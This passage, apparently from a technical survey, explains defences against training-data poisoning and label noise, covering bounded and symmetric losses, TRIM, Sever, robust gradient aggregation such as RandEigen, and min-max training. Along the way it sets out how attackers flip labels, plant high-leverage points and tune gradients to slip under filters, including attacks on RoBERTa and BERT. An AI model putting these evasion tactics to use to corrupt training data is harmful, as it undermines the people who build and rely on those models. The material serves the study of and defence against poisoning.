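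A more serious problem is that the bound holds for the global minimum of the objective, but a bounded loss makes the objective non-convex, so it can have several local minima. With a threshold of 5, there is one at a slope of 1 and another near 0, and a descent algorithm that starts from the squared-loss solution stays in the wrong one. With one parameter, it is easy to try every slope, but no known method can find the global minimum efficiently in general when there are thousands of parameters.

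### The same idea in classification

For a linear classifier with score $s$ and labels $y=\pm1$, the product $t=ys$ is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. Logistic regression uses the loss $\ln(1+e^{-t})$. Support vector machines (SVMs), which fit a boundary with a wide gap on both sides, use the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-t)$.

Both resemble Huber's loss. Their slopes never exceed 1, but the losses themselves keep growing as the margin falls. A point with a flipped label and a margin of −10 costs 11 under the hinge loss and about 10 under the logistic loss, so training may misclassify several honest points near the boundary to bring that one cost down. The ramp loss is the hinge loss cut off at 2:

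$$\min\big(2,\ \max(0,\,1-t)\big)$$

The ramp loss is flat below a margin of −1, so a point there contributes no gradient. The bound for Tukey's loss applies with $B=2$. Every misclassified point has a ramp loss of at least 1. So if an attacker corrupts 1% of a training set, the classifier with the lowest ramp loss on that set misclassifies a fraction of the clean training points no larger than the lowest average ramp loss achievable on the clean data plus 0.04. However, as before, finding that classifier is a non-convex problem.

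### Why some losses tolerate random label errors

Much of the recent work on robust losses is about wrong labels in neural networks, and it starts from a condition that Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended from two classes to many. A loss $L$ is symmetric if, for any input and any model $f$, the losses for all $K$ possible labels add up to the same constant:

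$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} L(f(x), i) = C$$

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the given label. It is not symmetric, and it has no maximum. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the total absolute difference between the network's probabilities and a perfect answer, which equals $2-2p_y$. The MAE is symmetric because the probabilities add up to 1, so its sum over all $K$ possible labels is always $2K-2$. The ramp loss is also symmetric, because its values at $t$ and $-t$ add up to 2.

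Now suppose each label is wrong with probability ε, whatever the input, and every wrong label is equally likely. Let $R$ be a model's average loss on clean data. On the noisy data, the right label contributes $(1-\varepsilon)R$. The wrong labels share the weight ε between them, and by symmetry their losses sum to $C$ minus the loss for the right label. The average noisy loss is therefore

$$(1-\varepsilon)R + \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}(C-R) \;=\; \frac{C\varepsilon}{K-1} + \left(1-\frac{K\varepsilon}{K-1}\right)R$$

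The first term is the same for every model. As long as ε is below $(K-1)/K$, the bracket is positive, so the model with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss. With ten classes, this holds until 90% of the labels are wrong. Setting $K=2$ and counting mistakes as the loss, with $C=1$, gives the formula for random label flips from the previous section, $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)R$.

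The derivation only works because ε is the same for every input. Suppose a spam filter trains on 1,000 emails, including 100 invoices, all legitimate. Rule A classifies every email correctly, and rule B does the same except that it calls invoices spam. If an attacker flips 100 labels at random, about 10 of them belong to invoices. Rule A then disagrees with 100 labels. Rule B disagrees with about 180, made up of the 90 invoices whose labels were not flipped and the 90 other emails whose labels were, so training picks rule A. If the attacker instead flips the labels of all 100 invoices, rule A still disagrees with 100 labels but rule B disagrees with none, so training picks rule B. Flipping 51 invoice labels would be enough for this, since rule A would disagree with 51 labels and rule B with 49.

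Ghosh and colleagues do allow the error rate to vary between inputs. If some model has zero loss on the clean data, a symmetric loss still finds a correct one, provided that the error rate stays below $(K-1)/K$ at every input. If the best clean loss is $\rho>0$, the loss on clean data rises to at most

$$\frac{\rho}{1-K\varepsilon_{\max}/(K-1)}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the highest error rate at any input. With two classes and an $\varepsilon_{\max}$ of 40%, that is five times ρ. An attacker who flips every invoice sets the rate to 100% there, and the guarantee disappears, although only a tenth of all the labels are wrong.

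### What Long and Servedio proved

Convex losses are attractive because every local minimum of the objective is a global minimum. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, showed that many of them can still fail badly for linear classifiers when labels are flipped at random. The result covers any loss that is a smooth, convex, decreasing function of the margin, has a negative slope at zero and tends to zero for large margins. This includes the logistic loss and the exponential loss of AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers by a weighted vote. For every such loss and every flip rate between 0 and one half, there is a set of four points that a linear classifier can label perfectly, but training with randomly flipped labels produces a classifier that gets two of them wrong.

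The construction can be checked with four points, all labelled positive. One lies at (1, 0), two lie at (0.02, −0.02), and one lies at (0.02, 0.10). The score is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with no constant term, so the weights (1, 0) classify every point correctly. If each point is copied ten times and one label in each ten is flipped, logistic regression gives weights of about (2.45, 9.27). The two points at (0.02, −0.02) then score −0.14, so half the original points are misclassified.

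The classifier gets those two points right only if $w_1$ exceeds $w_2$. But the flipped copy of (1, 0) incurs a large loss when $w_1$ is large, so $w_1$ stays small. The three points near the origin therefore have tiny scores. Increasing $w_2$ raises their average score with the least added loss, because it raises the score of the point at (0.02, 0.10) five times as much as it lowers the score of each of the other two. Long and Servedio proved that neither stopping training early nor limiting the total size of the weights prevents this failure.

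The theorem shows that bad datasets exist for each of these losses, but not that they are common. The hinge loss falls outside the definition because it has a corner, so the theorem does not settle whether it is safe. The proof also relies on linear classifiers, which have to trade many mistakes with small losses against a few with large losses. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to this restriction rather than to the losses. Long and Servedio mention boosting methods that tolerate random label flips by building branching programs, a more flexible kind of model.

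One convex loss, the unhinged loss $1-t$, is not covered by the theorem even for linear classifiers, because it can fall below zero without limit. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) obtained it in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* by removing the hinge loss's floor at zero. It is symmetric, since $(1-t)+(1+t)=2$. With a cap on the length of the weight vector, it gives the same classifier with random label flips as without them.

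The classifier that minimises the unhinged loss may still be useless, because noise tolerance means only that noise makes the result no worse. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) describes clean data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but on which the unhinged loss reaches only 50% accuracy. A more basic objection is that the loss offers no protection against an availability attack that plants a single point, even though it tolerates random label flips perfectly. The weights that minimise it point in the direction of the average of $yx$ over the training set, and an attacker can turn that average in any direction by planting one point with a very large input.

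*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the multi-class unhinged loss is essentially the only convex and symmetric loss among those that treat all classes alike and never increase as the score of the right class rises. A defender who wants a different symmetric loss therefore has to give up convexity.

### Generalised cross-entropy and slow fitting

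Training a neural network is already a non-convex problem, so giving up a convex loss matters less there. The main drawback is that networks learn slowly with robust losses. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) trained a network on clean images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With the MAE, its accuracy peaked at 38.29% in 2,000 passes through the data, whereas with cross-entropy it reached 39.92% after seven.

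Their remedy, generalised cross-entropy, has a setting $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$L_q = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

The generalised loss becomes cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0 and is half the MAE at $q=1$. Its maximum is $1/q$. The value of $q$ also affects how strongly a point pushes up the network's score for its label. The push is $1-p_y$ under cross-entropy and $p_y^{\,q}(1-p_y)$ under the generalised loss. When the network gives a label a probability of 0.001, the push is 0.999 under cross-entropy, 0.008 at $q=0.7$ and 0.001 at $q=1$. If the label has been flipped, the defender wants a small push.

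But an untrained network with 1,000 classes gives every label a probability of about 0.001, so clean points have just as little influence at the start of training. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) describes work by Staats and colleagues on WebVision, an image dataset with 1,000 classes, where networks trained with robust losses that had worked on smaller datasets largely failed to learn. Staats and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a constant, which depends only on the number of classes, to the network's scores.

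Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a truncated version, which is constant whenever the probability the network assigns to the label is below a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.5 and alternate between fitting the network and reselecting which points to ignore. The threshold is a second setting for the defender to tune, and the right value depends on how many labels are wrong.

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, introduce ANTIDOTE, a method that minimises the loss over both the model and the weights of the training points, within a budget that limits how far the weights can move from equal. In one version, a point with loss $L$ has a weight proportional to $e^{-L/\lambda}$, where λ adjusts during training, so points that the model fits badly lose influence. They prove that the method recovers the true labels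 if the model can represent them, the flip rate is the same for every input, no wrong label is as common as the right one, and the budget matches the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, the budget for that version is $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip violates the condition that the flip rate is the same for every input.

Even under random errors, the results vary between datasets. *rSDNet* (2026) reports tests with a share of the training labels randomly changed to other classes. With half the labels wrong, the MAE and generalised cross-entropy at $q=0.7$ both stayed above 95% accuracy on MNIST, and generalised cross-entropy reached 83.39% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. On the harder CIFAR-10, the MAE scored about 10% at every noise level, which is no better than guessing among its ten classes.

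Training for longer can also undo the benefit. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-100, accuracy under generalised cross-entropy rose quickly, then stalled or fell as the network began to fit the wrong labels. Bounding the loss does not prevent this, because a large network can fit every training label, including the flipped ones, which brings its total loss close to zero under any of these losses.

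### Tests with flipped labels

When labels were flipped at random in the MNIST experiment by Khan and Abusaqer, a linear SVM lost 4.95 percentage points of accuracy and logistic regression lost seven. The SVM still ended up less accurate than logistic regression, because it fell from 84.00% to 79.05%. On Fashion-MNIST the SVM lost 6.60 points with 10% of the labels flipped and 6.00 with 20%, so differences of about a point mean little. The ranking of models also varies between studies. Random forests, which average many decision trees, were the most robust models in those experiments and the least robust in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), where an SVM was among the most robust.

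The best recent evidence on label flips chosen by an attacker comes from *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025). The paper proposes a defence that trains against simulated flips and compares it with ordinary models, including SVMs with the hinge loss. The SVMs use a radial kernel, which implicitly maps every input to a vector of length 1, so no point has extra leverage. A fixed setting also limits each point's weight, so these SVMs fully cap the influence of one point.

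The first test used 2,000 points in two dimensions, arranged in two interlocking half-moons. The attack flipped labels of points far from the boundary of a linear classifier trained on clean data. Bal and colleagues report these final accuracies on clean test data, averaged over five runs:

| Labels flipped | SVM with hinge loss | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| 5% | 95.7% | 92.6% |
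| 10% | 90.0% | 85.5% |
| 15% | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| 20% | 77.1% | 78.7% |
| 25% | 71.7% | 64.7% |

The SVM did better at low flip rates but lost its advantage at 15% and 20%. Capping each point's influence helps less as the number of corrupted points grows, because their small effects add up in the same direction. Stronger attacks probably exist, since Bal and colleagues argue that flipping the points that define the boundary does more damage than flipping distant ones.

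The second test used 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and the language model RoBERTa. The attack flipped the labels of the reviews that most affected a RoBERTa model trained on clean labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 77.2%, while that of an SVM trained on features from a fine-tuned RoBERTa fell only from 91.1% to 85.8%. This comparison somewhat favours the SVM, because the attack targeted RoBERTa.

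The hinge loss caps a point's influence, but its value can grow without limit, and the main comparisons in these tests include no loss with a maximum value. Birrell and Ebrahimi name label poisoning as one of their motives, but their experiments use random, class-dependent and naturally occurring label errors, as do those in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*. The ramp loss and generalised cross-entropy therefore remain largely untested against well-chosen label flips, and a defender who relies on either should test it against such flips before deployment.

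## Dropping suspect points by their loss or their gradient

A capped loss still lets every corrupted point pull on the model a little, and many small pulls add up. A defender can instead leave the most suspicious points out of the fit. But identifying those points takes a good model, which in turn takes clean points to fit. Two algorithms, TRIM and Sever, deal with this by alternating between fitting the model and choosing which points to keep. TRIM selects points by their loss, while Sever uses their gradients, the pull that each point exerts on the parameters.

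### TRIM

Jagielski and colleagues designed TRIM to protect linear regression against their own attacks. It minimises a trimmed loss, an objective that counts only the points with the smallest losses and ignores a set number of others. If the training set has $N$ points, of which $n$ are honest and $p$ are planted, TRIM looks for the parameters θ and the set $I$ of $n$ points that together give the lowest loss:

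$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\ L(D^{I}, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |I| = n$$

Here $D^I$ stands for the points in $I$, and $L$ is the mean squared error plus any penalty on large weights. Trying every possible set is hopeless, since there are about 17 trillion ways to leave ten points out of 100. TRIM therefore searches in steps:

1. Pick $n$ points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all $N$ points under this model.
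3. Keep the $n$ points with the smallest residuals and refit the model to those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

TRIM always terminates. Selecting the points with the smallest residuals under the current model cannot raise the loss, and neither can refitting the model to those points. The loss falls in every round except the last, so no set of points repeats before then, and there are only finitely many sets. In the experiments, TRIM never needed more than a few dozen rounds.

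Jagielski and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. Let $\alpha=p/n$ be the number of planted points per honest one, which is 0.25 when the contamination rate is 20%. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that ordinary training would find on the clean data $D$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the best solution of the trimmed problem. If α is below 1, there is a set $D'$ of $(1-\alpha)n$ honest points on which

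$$\mathrm{MSE}(D', \hat\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,L(D, \theta^*)$$

The bound holds because one option is to keep exactly the honest points and use $\theta^*$, so the best solution has a total loss of at most $nL(D,\theta^*)$. At most $\alpha n$ of the points it keeps are planted, so at least $(1-\alpha)n$ are honest, and their squared errors add up to at most that total. Dividing by $(1-\alpha)n$ gives the bound. When $\alpha$ is 0.2, the error on $D'$ is at most 1.25 times the clean loss.

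Unusually, the bound needs no assumption about how the data are distributed, but it does not cover the honest points that TRIM drops. Suppose 100 honest patient records include ten carriers of a rare gene variant that lowers the right dose of a drug by 5 mg. An attacker adds ten noise-free records of carriers in which the variant raises the dose by 5 mg. Dropping the ten honest carriers then gives a lower loss than dropping the planted ones. The bound still holds because the model fits the other 90 honest patients well, but every carrier gets a dose that is 10 mg too high.

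### Where the alternation gets stuck

The bound also applies only to the global minimum of the trimmed loss, and TRIM may stop at a local one. This can happen in the ten-point regression from the previous section, which has nine honest points at $x=1$, $y=1$ and a planted one at $x=1000$, $y=0$. A fit to all ten has a slope near 0 and gives the planted point the smallest residual, so TRIM drops an honest point instead. Refitting to the other nine leaves the slope near 0, so TRIM drops an honest point again in the next round and stops with an average loss of 0.89. A slope of 1 would give a trimmed loss of 0.

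TRIM finds the right slope from a random start only if the starting set omits the planted point, which has a probability of one in ten. A defender could run TRIM from 22 random starts and keep the result with the lowest loss, which would raise the chance of success to 90%. But if ten of 100 points were planted at $x=1000$, the starting set would have to omit all ten, and the chance of that is one in 17 trillion.

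Smaller starting sets are more likely to be clean. Proda, a variant that Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, fits a model to each of many small random groups of points. For each model, it takes the $n$ points closest to the fit, refits to those, and finally keeps the solution with the lowest error. A group of $\gamma$ points is clean with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^\gamma$, where ε is the contamination rate. To reduce the chance of having no clean group to δ, Proda needs

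$$\beta = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^{\gamma}\big)}$$

groups. Wen and colleagues set δ to 0.00001. In the ten-point regression a single point determines the slope, so $\gamma$ can be 1, and five groups are enough.

The number of groups does not depend on the size of the training set, but it grows exponentially with $\gamma$, which must exceed the number of features. At a contamination rate of 20%, a model with five features needs 38 groups of six points. With 50 points per group, about 807,000 groups would be needed, and the housing data that both teams used, which has 275 features, would need more than $10^{27}$. Wen and colleagues tested the defence on only three to eight features per dataset, citing computational limits. Proda is therefore an option only for regressions with few features.

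### How well TRIM works, and what it has to know

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, using 1,400 records from each dataset and contamination rates from 4% to 20%. They used ridge regression and LASSO, two kinds of linear regression that penalise large weights in different ways. TRIM's test error was never more than 1% above that of a model trained without poison, and for LASSO on the housing data it was 6.42% lower.

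Other defences did much worse than TRIM against the same attack. With ridge regression on the housing data, the attack multiplied the error by 60 when there was no defence. RANSAC, an older method that fits models to random subsets and looks for one with few outliers, still left the error at 4.66 times its original level. Huber's loss made the error 3.28 times as high as it was with no defence. TRIM was also the fastest method, averaging 0.02 seconds on the housing data.

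These results are good partly because the tests suited TRIM. Every feature lay between 0 and 1, so no planted point could have the leverage that defeats TRIM in the ten-point regression. The attacks targeted undefended regression and were not designed to counter trimming; a later section covers attacks that are. TRIM was also given the true number of planted points, which a real defender does not have.

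Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested how TRIM performs when the defender assumes the wrong poisoning rate. Their attack, Flip, copies real records whose target value lies near one end of its range and moves the target to the other end. They poisoned the same three datasets at a rate of 4%, then ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0% to 10%. Test error was lowest when the assumed rate was correct. When the assumed rate is too low, some planted points stay in the training set. A rate that is too high makes TRIM discard honest points as well, and because it picks those that fit worst, the model loses information about unusual cases.

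The held-out data normally used to choose such a setting may be poisoned too. Müller and colleagues propose iTrim, which runs TRIM at increasing rates and tracks the training loss. The loss falls steeply while TRIM is removing planted points, then levels off. iTrim picks the first rate at which the loss drops by less than a small threshold from the previous rate. On 26 datasets with true rates from 0% to 10%, iTrim consistently gave lower errors than TRIM with an assumed rate of 14%. For warfarin, 2% poisoning raised the median absolute error of seven models from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51.

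A model with Huber's loss needed no extra defence in the warfarin test, where its error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. This differs from the earlier housing result because the attacks differ. Flip keeps the inputs of real records and changes only the target, so its points have no unusual leverage, and Huber's loss handles such points well. Flip also produces the large losses that iTrim relies on. In the ten-point regression, by contrast, the average loss goes from 0.90 to 0.89 when TRIM drops its first honest point and to 0.88 when it drops a second, so iTrim could not use the losses to decide where to stop.

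### Sever

A planted point can have a small loss, but it cannot move the model without a large gradient, or many planted points with gradients that point the same way. Sever, by Diakonikolas and colleagues, looks for these gradients. It works with any training method that settles where the average gradient is close to zero:

1. Train the model on all the points.
2. Compute the gradient of each point's loss at the trained parameters.
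3. Centre the gradients by subtracting their average from each.
4. Find the direction in which the centred gradients vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred gradient in each row.
5. Score each point by the square of its centred gradient's component in that direction.
6. Remove points with high scores, retrain on the rest, and repeat until the scores are small.

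On the ten-point regression, Sever succeeds where TRIM fails. A point's gradient is $x(\theta x-y)$. At the fitted slope of about 0.000009, this is about −1 for each honest point and about 9 for the planted one, because the gradients sum to zero at the minimum and the planted point must balance all nine honest points. With one parameter there is only one direction, and the average gradient is zero, so each point's score is its squared gradient. The planted point scores about 81 and each honest point about 1. Sever removes the planted point, retraining gives a slope of 1, and all the remaining gradients are zero.

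An attacker can lower the scores by spreading the attack over more points. Three planted points with high leverage need gradients of only 3 each, and score 9. But the attack budget limits how many points the attacker can plant.

For a model with a single parameter, filtering by gradient length would work as well as filtering by Sever's scores. It fails when there are many parameters, because honest gradients are then long too. If each of $d$ coordinates varies with a standard deviation of 1, a typical honest gradient has a length of about $\sqrt d$, which is 100 for a model with 10,000 parameters. An attacker can plant points whose gradients also have length 100 but all point the same way, and a filter based only on length cannot detect them. If these points make up 1% of the data, they shift the average gradient by 1 in that direction, while the honest gradients point in different directions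 and largely cancel out. Sever's scores separate the two groups easily, with about 9,800 for a planted point and about 2 on average for an honest one.

### What Sever guarantees

The theorem about Sever holds even under strong contamination at a rate of ε. It makes two assumptions about the gradients of the good points, and both must hold at every setting of the parameters. Their variance must be at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and their average must lie within $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the true average gradient, the one that unlimited clean data would give. Then, with a probability of at least 90%, Sever returns parameters from which no small step lowers the true loss at a rate faster than

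$$\gamma + O(\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon})$$

Here γ is the inaccuracy of the training method itself, and the $O$ omits a constant factor. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. Quadrupling the contamination rate doubles the second term.

The square root comes from the attacker's trade-off between shifting the average and adding variance. If a share ε of the gradients lies at a distance $a$ from the honest average, all in one direction, they move the overall average by about $\varepsilon a$ and add about $\varepsilon a^2$ to the variance in that direction. Sever keeps removing points while the variance is well above $\sigma^2$, so the planted gradients can stay only if $\varepsilon a^2$ is no larger than about $\sigma^2$. That limits $a$ to about $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the shift to about $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. With 10,000 parameters and 1% contamination, the attacker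 can cause a shift on the order of 0.1 instead of 1.

The proof must also show that Sever does not remove too many honest points. In the version that Diakonikolas and colleagues analyse, each round draws a threshold at random between zero and the highest score, and removes every point that reaches it. A point's chance of removal is therefore proportional to its score. In the ten-point regression, a round always removes the planted point and has a 1 in 81 chance of removing each honest point. Whenever the variance is too large, the planted points have at least as much total score as the honest ones, so on average each round removes at least as many planted points as honest ones. When the variance is small, the average gradient must be close to the true one, and Sever can stop.

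The rounds can still go badly by chance, but the proof shows that, with probability at least 90%, Sever discards at most $11\varepsilon n$ points in total. At a contamination rate of 1%, that is up to 11% of the training set.

For a convex loss, the theorem implies that the true loss exceeds its lowest possible value by at most $O((\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon+\gamma)r)$, provided no allowed parameter vector is longer than $r$. A defender cannot easily calculate this bound, because the constants are unspecified and $\sigma$ describes clean gradients that the defender may never have seen. The amount of data required also depends on the number of parameters, even though the error does not. A linear classifier with the hinge or logistic loss needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ points, ignoring logarithmic factors.

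Diakonikolas and colleagues say Sever's main assumption is the limit on σ. This assumption held on their datasets, but they note that real gradients often vary a lot in a few directions and little in the rest. An attacker could hide planted gradients in a direction where the clean ones already vary widely.

### The Enron test

The main classification test trained an SVM to recognise spam in the Enron corpus, using 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features. At 1% contamination, the theory requires about 500,000 emails, so Sever's performance here is an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

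The experiments used a simpler version of Sever that removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring points in each of two rounds, instead of using random thresholds, and treats spam and legitimate mail separately. The other methods removed emails with unusual inputs, large losses or large gradients, or used RANSAC or no defence. Diakonikolas and colleagues tried 96 settings of a strong published attack. Without poison, the SVM misclassified 3% of test emails. At a contamination rate of 1%, Sever's worst error over all the attacks was 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for the other methods.

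At 3% contamination, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. The error never exceeded 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks tested at this rate, so the other six caused the rise. In those six, the SVM at first classified some of the planted emails correctly. A point well on the right side of the boundary has zero hinge loss and therefore no gradient, so Sever had no gradient to score for these emails. After Sever removed the first planted emails, the boundary moved and the hidden ones ended up on the wrong side, where they began to raise the error. A third round of removal brought the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks.

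The repair is easy, but Diakonikolas and colleagues knew they needed it because they could measure the error on clean test emails. They also used the true contamination rate to decide how many points to remove, so Sever, like TRIM, depended on a number that a defender has to guess.

A regression test on drug data gave a less dramatic result. When 10% of the points were planted, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 without poison. As in the ten-point regression, the planted points pushed the model towards predicting zero for everything. Once the contamination rate passed about 5.5%, most of the other filters did worse than no defence, because they removed mainly honest points and so increased the planted share of the remaining data.

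### Averaging gradients robustly at every step

Sever lets training finish before it looks at the gradients. A defender can also intervene at each step of training. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters against the average gradient, and that average is as easy to corrupt as the mean of ten sensor readings. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, replace it with a robust estimate $g$:

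$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g(\theta_t)$$

where η is the step size. After each step, the method also moves the parameters back into an allowed region if they have left it. The advantage is that any method for estimating a mean from contaminated data becomes a method for training a model.

In the ten-point regression, the median gradient is a good enough estimate. Each honest point has a gradient of $\theta-1$ and the planted point has one of $1{,}000{,}000\,\theta$. The median is $\theta-1$ whatever the planted point's gradient is, so descent leads to a slope of 1 from any starting point. The method avoids the alternation in which TRIM gets stuck because it never relies on a first fit that includes the planted point.

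The guarantee covers Huber's contamination model and assumes that the true loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount τ in every direction. If the gradient estimate is never off by more than $e$, descent can settle only where the true gradient has a length of at most $e$. Strong convexity makes the true gradient at least τ times as long as the distance to the best parameters, so that distance is at most $e/\tau$. Prasad and colleagues work this out for linear and logistic regression. For logistic regression, they also have to limit the size of the parameters, because the loss flattens out when the parameters are large.

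Diakonikolas and colleagues analysed a similar algorithm but preferred Sever in practice, because a round of filtering takes more computation than a step of gradient descent and they found that few rounds removed any points.

Cost is the main obstacle for large models. Taking the median of each coordinate separately is fast, but small errors in many coordinates add up, and the total can grow with $\sqrt d$. Filters that look for the direction of greatest variance avoid this, but their running time grows at least with $nd^2$ for $n$ gradients of $d$ coordinates. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, reduce this to little more than $nd$, about the time it takes to read the gradients. ("Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for participants who may behave in any way at all.)

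RandEigen first projects the gradients at random onto a space with only about $\log d$ dimensions, which roughly preserves the distances between them. It then finds the direction of greatest variance and removes gradients at random, with a higher probability for those further from the average in that direction. It repeats this until the variance stops changing, or until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds or removals, and then averages the remaining gradients in their original form. Unlike earlier filters, RandEigen doesn't require the variance of clean gradients to decide when to stop, although it still needs an assumed contamination rate.

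For contamination rates up to one twelfth, Lee and colleagues prove that the expected distance between RandEigen's average and the clean average is at most

$$\sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}+2\right)\sqrt{\|\Sigma\|}$$

where $\sqrt{\|\Sigma\|}$ is the standard deviation of the clean gradients in the direction where they vary most. The proof assumes that removing a small share of the clean gradients never changes their average much. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, but it is loose. At a rate of one twelfth, it allows a shift of 116 standard deviations. At 1% it allows 903, since the formula grows as the contamination shrinks. (A defender can get the lower figure by running the algorithm as if the rate were one twelfth, at the risk of losing more honest gradients.) Ignoring constants, a method whose error grows with $\sqrt d$ would allow 512 for a small image model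 with about 260,000 parameters. The theoretical advantage therefore appears only in larger models.

### Deep networks

Sever's theorem does not require a convex loss, so in principle it applies to neural networks. But without convexity it guarantees only parameters that no small step would improve much, and the resulting model may still be poor. The main experiments used ridge regression and SVMs, so they do not show how Sever performs on deep networks.

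There is also reason to expect TRIM and Sever to work poorly on large networks. In the Enron test, planted emails escaped removal because the SVM had fitted them. Once a large network has similarly fitted all its training points, every loss and gradient is close to zero, which leaves little basis for telling planted points from clean ones. A defender would have to apply either method before the network has fitted the planted points.

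Trimming can work for small networks. In the warfarin test by Müller and colleagues, 2% poisoning raised a neural network's error from 10.05 to 12.33, and iTrim reduced it to 9.86. They also tried an attack by Jagielski and colleagues that places points in the extreme corners of the input space. Even at 10% contamination, it raised a neural network's error only from 0.051 to 0.055. Real data are rare in those corners, so the network could fit the planted points without changing its predictions elsewhere.

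The best evidence for larger networks comes from Lee and colleagues, who mostly tested federated learning, in which many clients compute gradients on their own data and send them to a server. The attacker controls a fifth of the clients and can make them send any gradients, which is more power than a data poisoner has. The table shows accuracy under HiDRA, an attack that aims to lower overall accuracy and was designed to defeat earlier filters.

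| Model and task | No attack, plain average | HiDRA, plain average | HiDRA, earlier filter | HiDRA, RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, MNIST | 94.5% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Small image network, Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| BERT language model, sentiment of film reviews | 94.45% | 44.77% | 43.66% | 92.66% |

With no attack, RandEigen reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points. On the image tasks, it took two to three seconds per training step, compared with more than 30 seconds for the earlier filters and less than a hundredth of a second for a plain average.

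The earlier filters failed for practical reasons. To fit in memory, they divided each gradient into pieces of 1,000 coordinates and filtered the pieces separately, so the guarantee no longer covered the whole gradient. They also used a fixed threshold, and HiDRA placed its gradients just below it. RandEigen has neither weakness, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this version of HiDRA was tuned to the fixed thresholds. The table therefore shows that RandEigen stops an attack built for other defences. An attacker who knew about RandEigen might do better, since the bound is loose enough to allow it.

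Lee and colleagues also tested the defence against two attacks on ordinary training with a central dataset of MNIST images, and the success rates fell from 87.0% to 4.2% and from 93.0% to 3.1%. Both attacks were targeted, so the results provide little evidence about poisoned data meant to make a deep network worse in general. Lee and colleagues also warn that limiting the shift at each step is not a complete defence, because an attack might succeed through many small shifts.

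Ordinary training uses a small random batch at each step, and the share of corrupted points varies from batch to batch. If 5% of the training set is corrupted, about one in five batches of 32 contains three or more corrupted points. That is more than one twelfth of the batch, so the bound does not cover those steps, even though the training set as a whole is within the limit.

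## Training against worst-case labels and inputs

Trimming and gradient filters only work if they can find the corrupted points. A defender who doubts that can keep every point and look for a model that would do well even if the data were wrong in the worst way the attack budget allows. This is min-max training:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{D'\in U(D)}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D'}\ell(\theta;\,x,y)$$

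The set $U(D)$ contains every dataset that an opponent could make from the training set $D$ within the budget, for example by flipping up to $k$ labels or moving every input feature by up to $\delta$. This opponent is a routine in the training program that simulates what the real attacker, who has already acted, may have done.

For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the worst change to an input has a simple form. Moving each of the $d$ features by $\delta$ in the most harmful direction lowers a point's margin by

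$$\delta\,(|w_1|+\dots+|w_d|)$$

The penalty covers every weight, so a classifier that relies on thousands of faint signals is penalised as much as one that relies on a few strong ones. Neural networks have no such formula, so developers approximate the worst change by taking several small gradient steps on the input, each raising the loss, and then update the model on the altered input. This procedure, called adversarial training, began as a defence against attackers who alter inputs at test time. Each step on the input takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

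### A confusion about weights

Distributionally robust optimisation sounds like the same idea, but its most common form has the opposite effect on outliers. There the opponent leaves the points alone and changes how much each one counts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q\in Q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell(\theta;\,x_i,y_i)$$

The weights $q_i$ add up to 1, and $Q$ limits how far they may be from equal. Developers use this method to stop a model from neglecting rare groups, whose high losses barely affect an average. With poisoned data, the planted points may have the highest losses.

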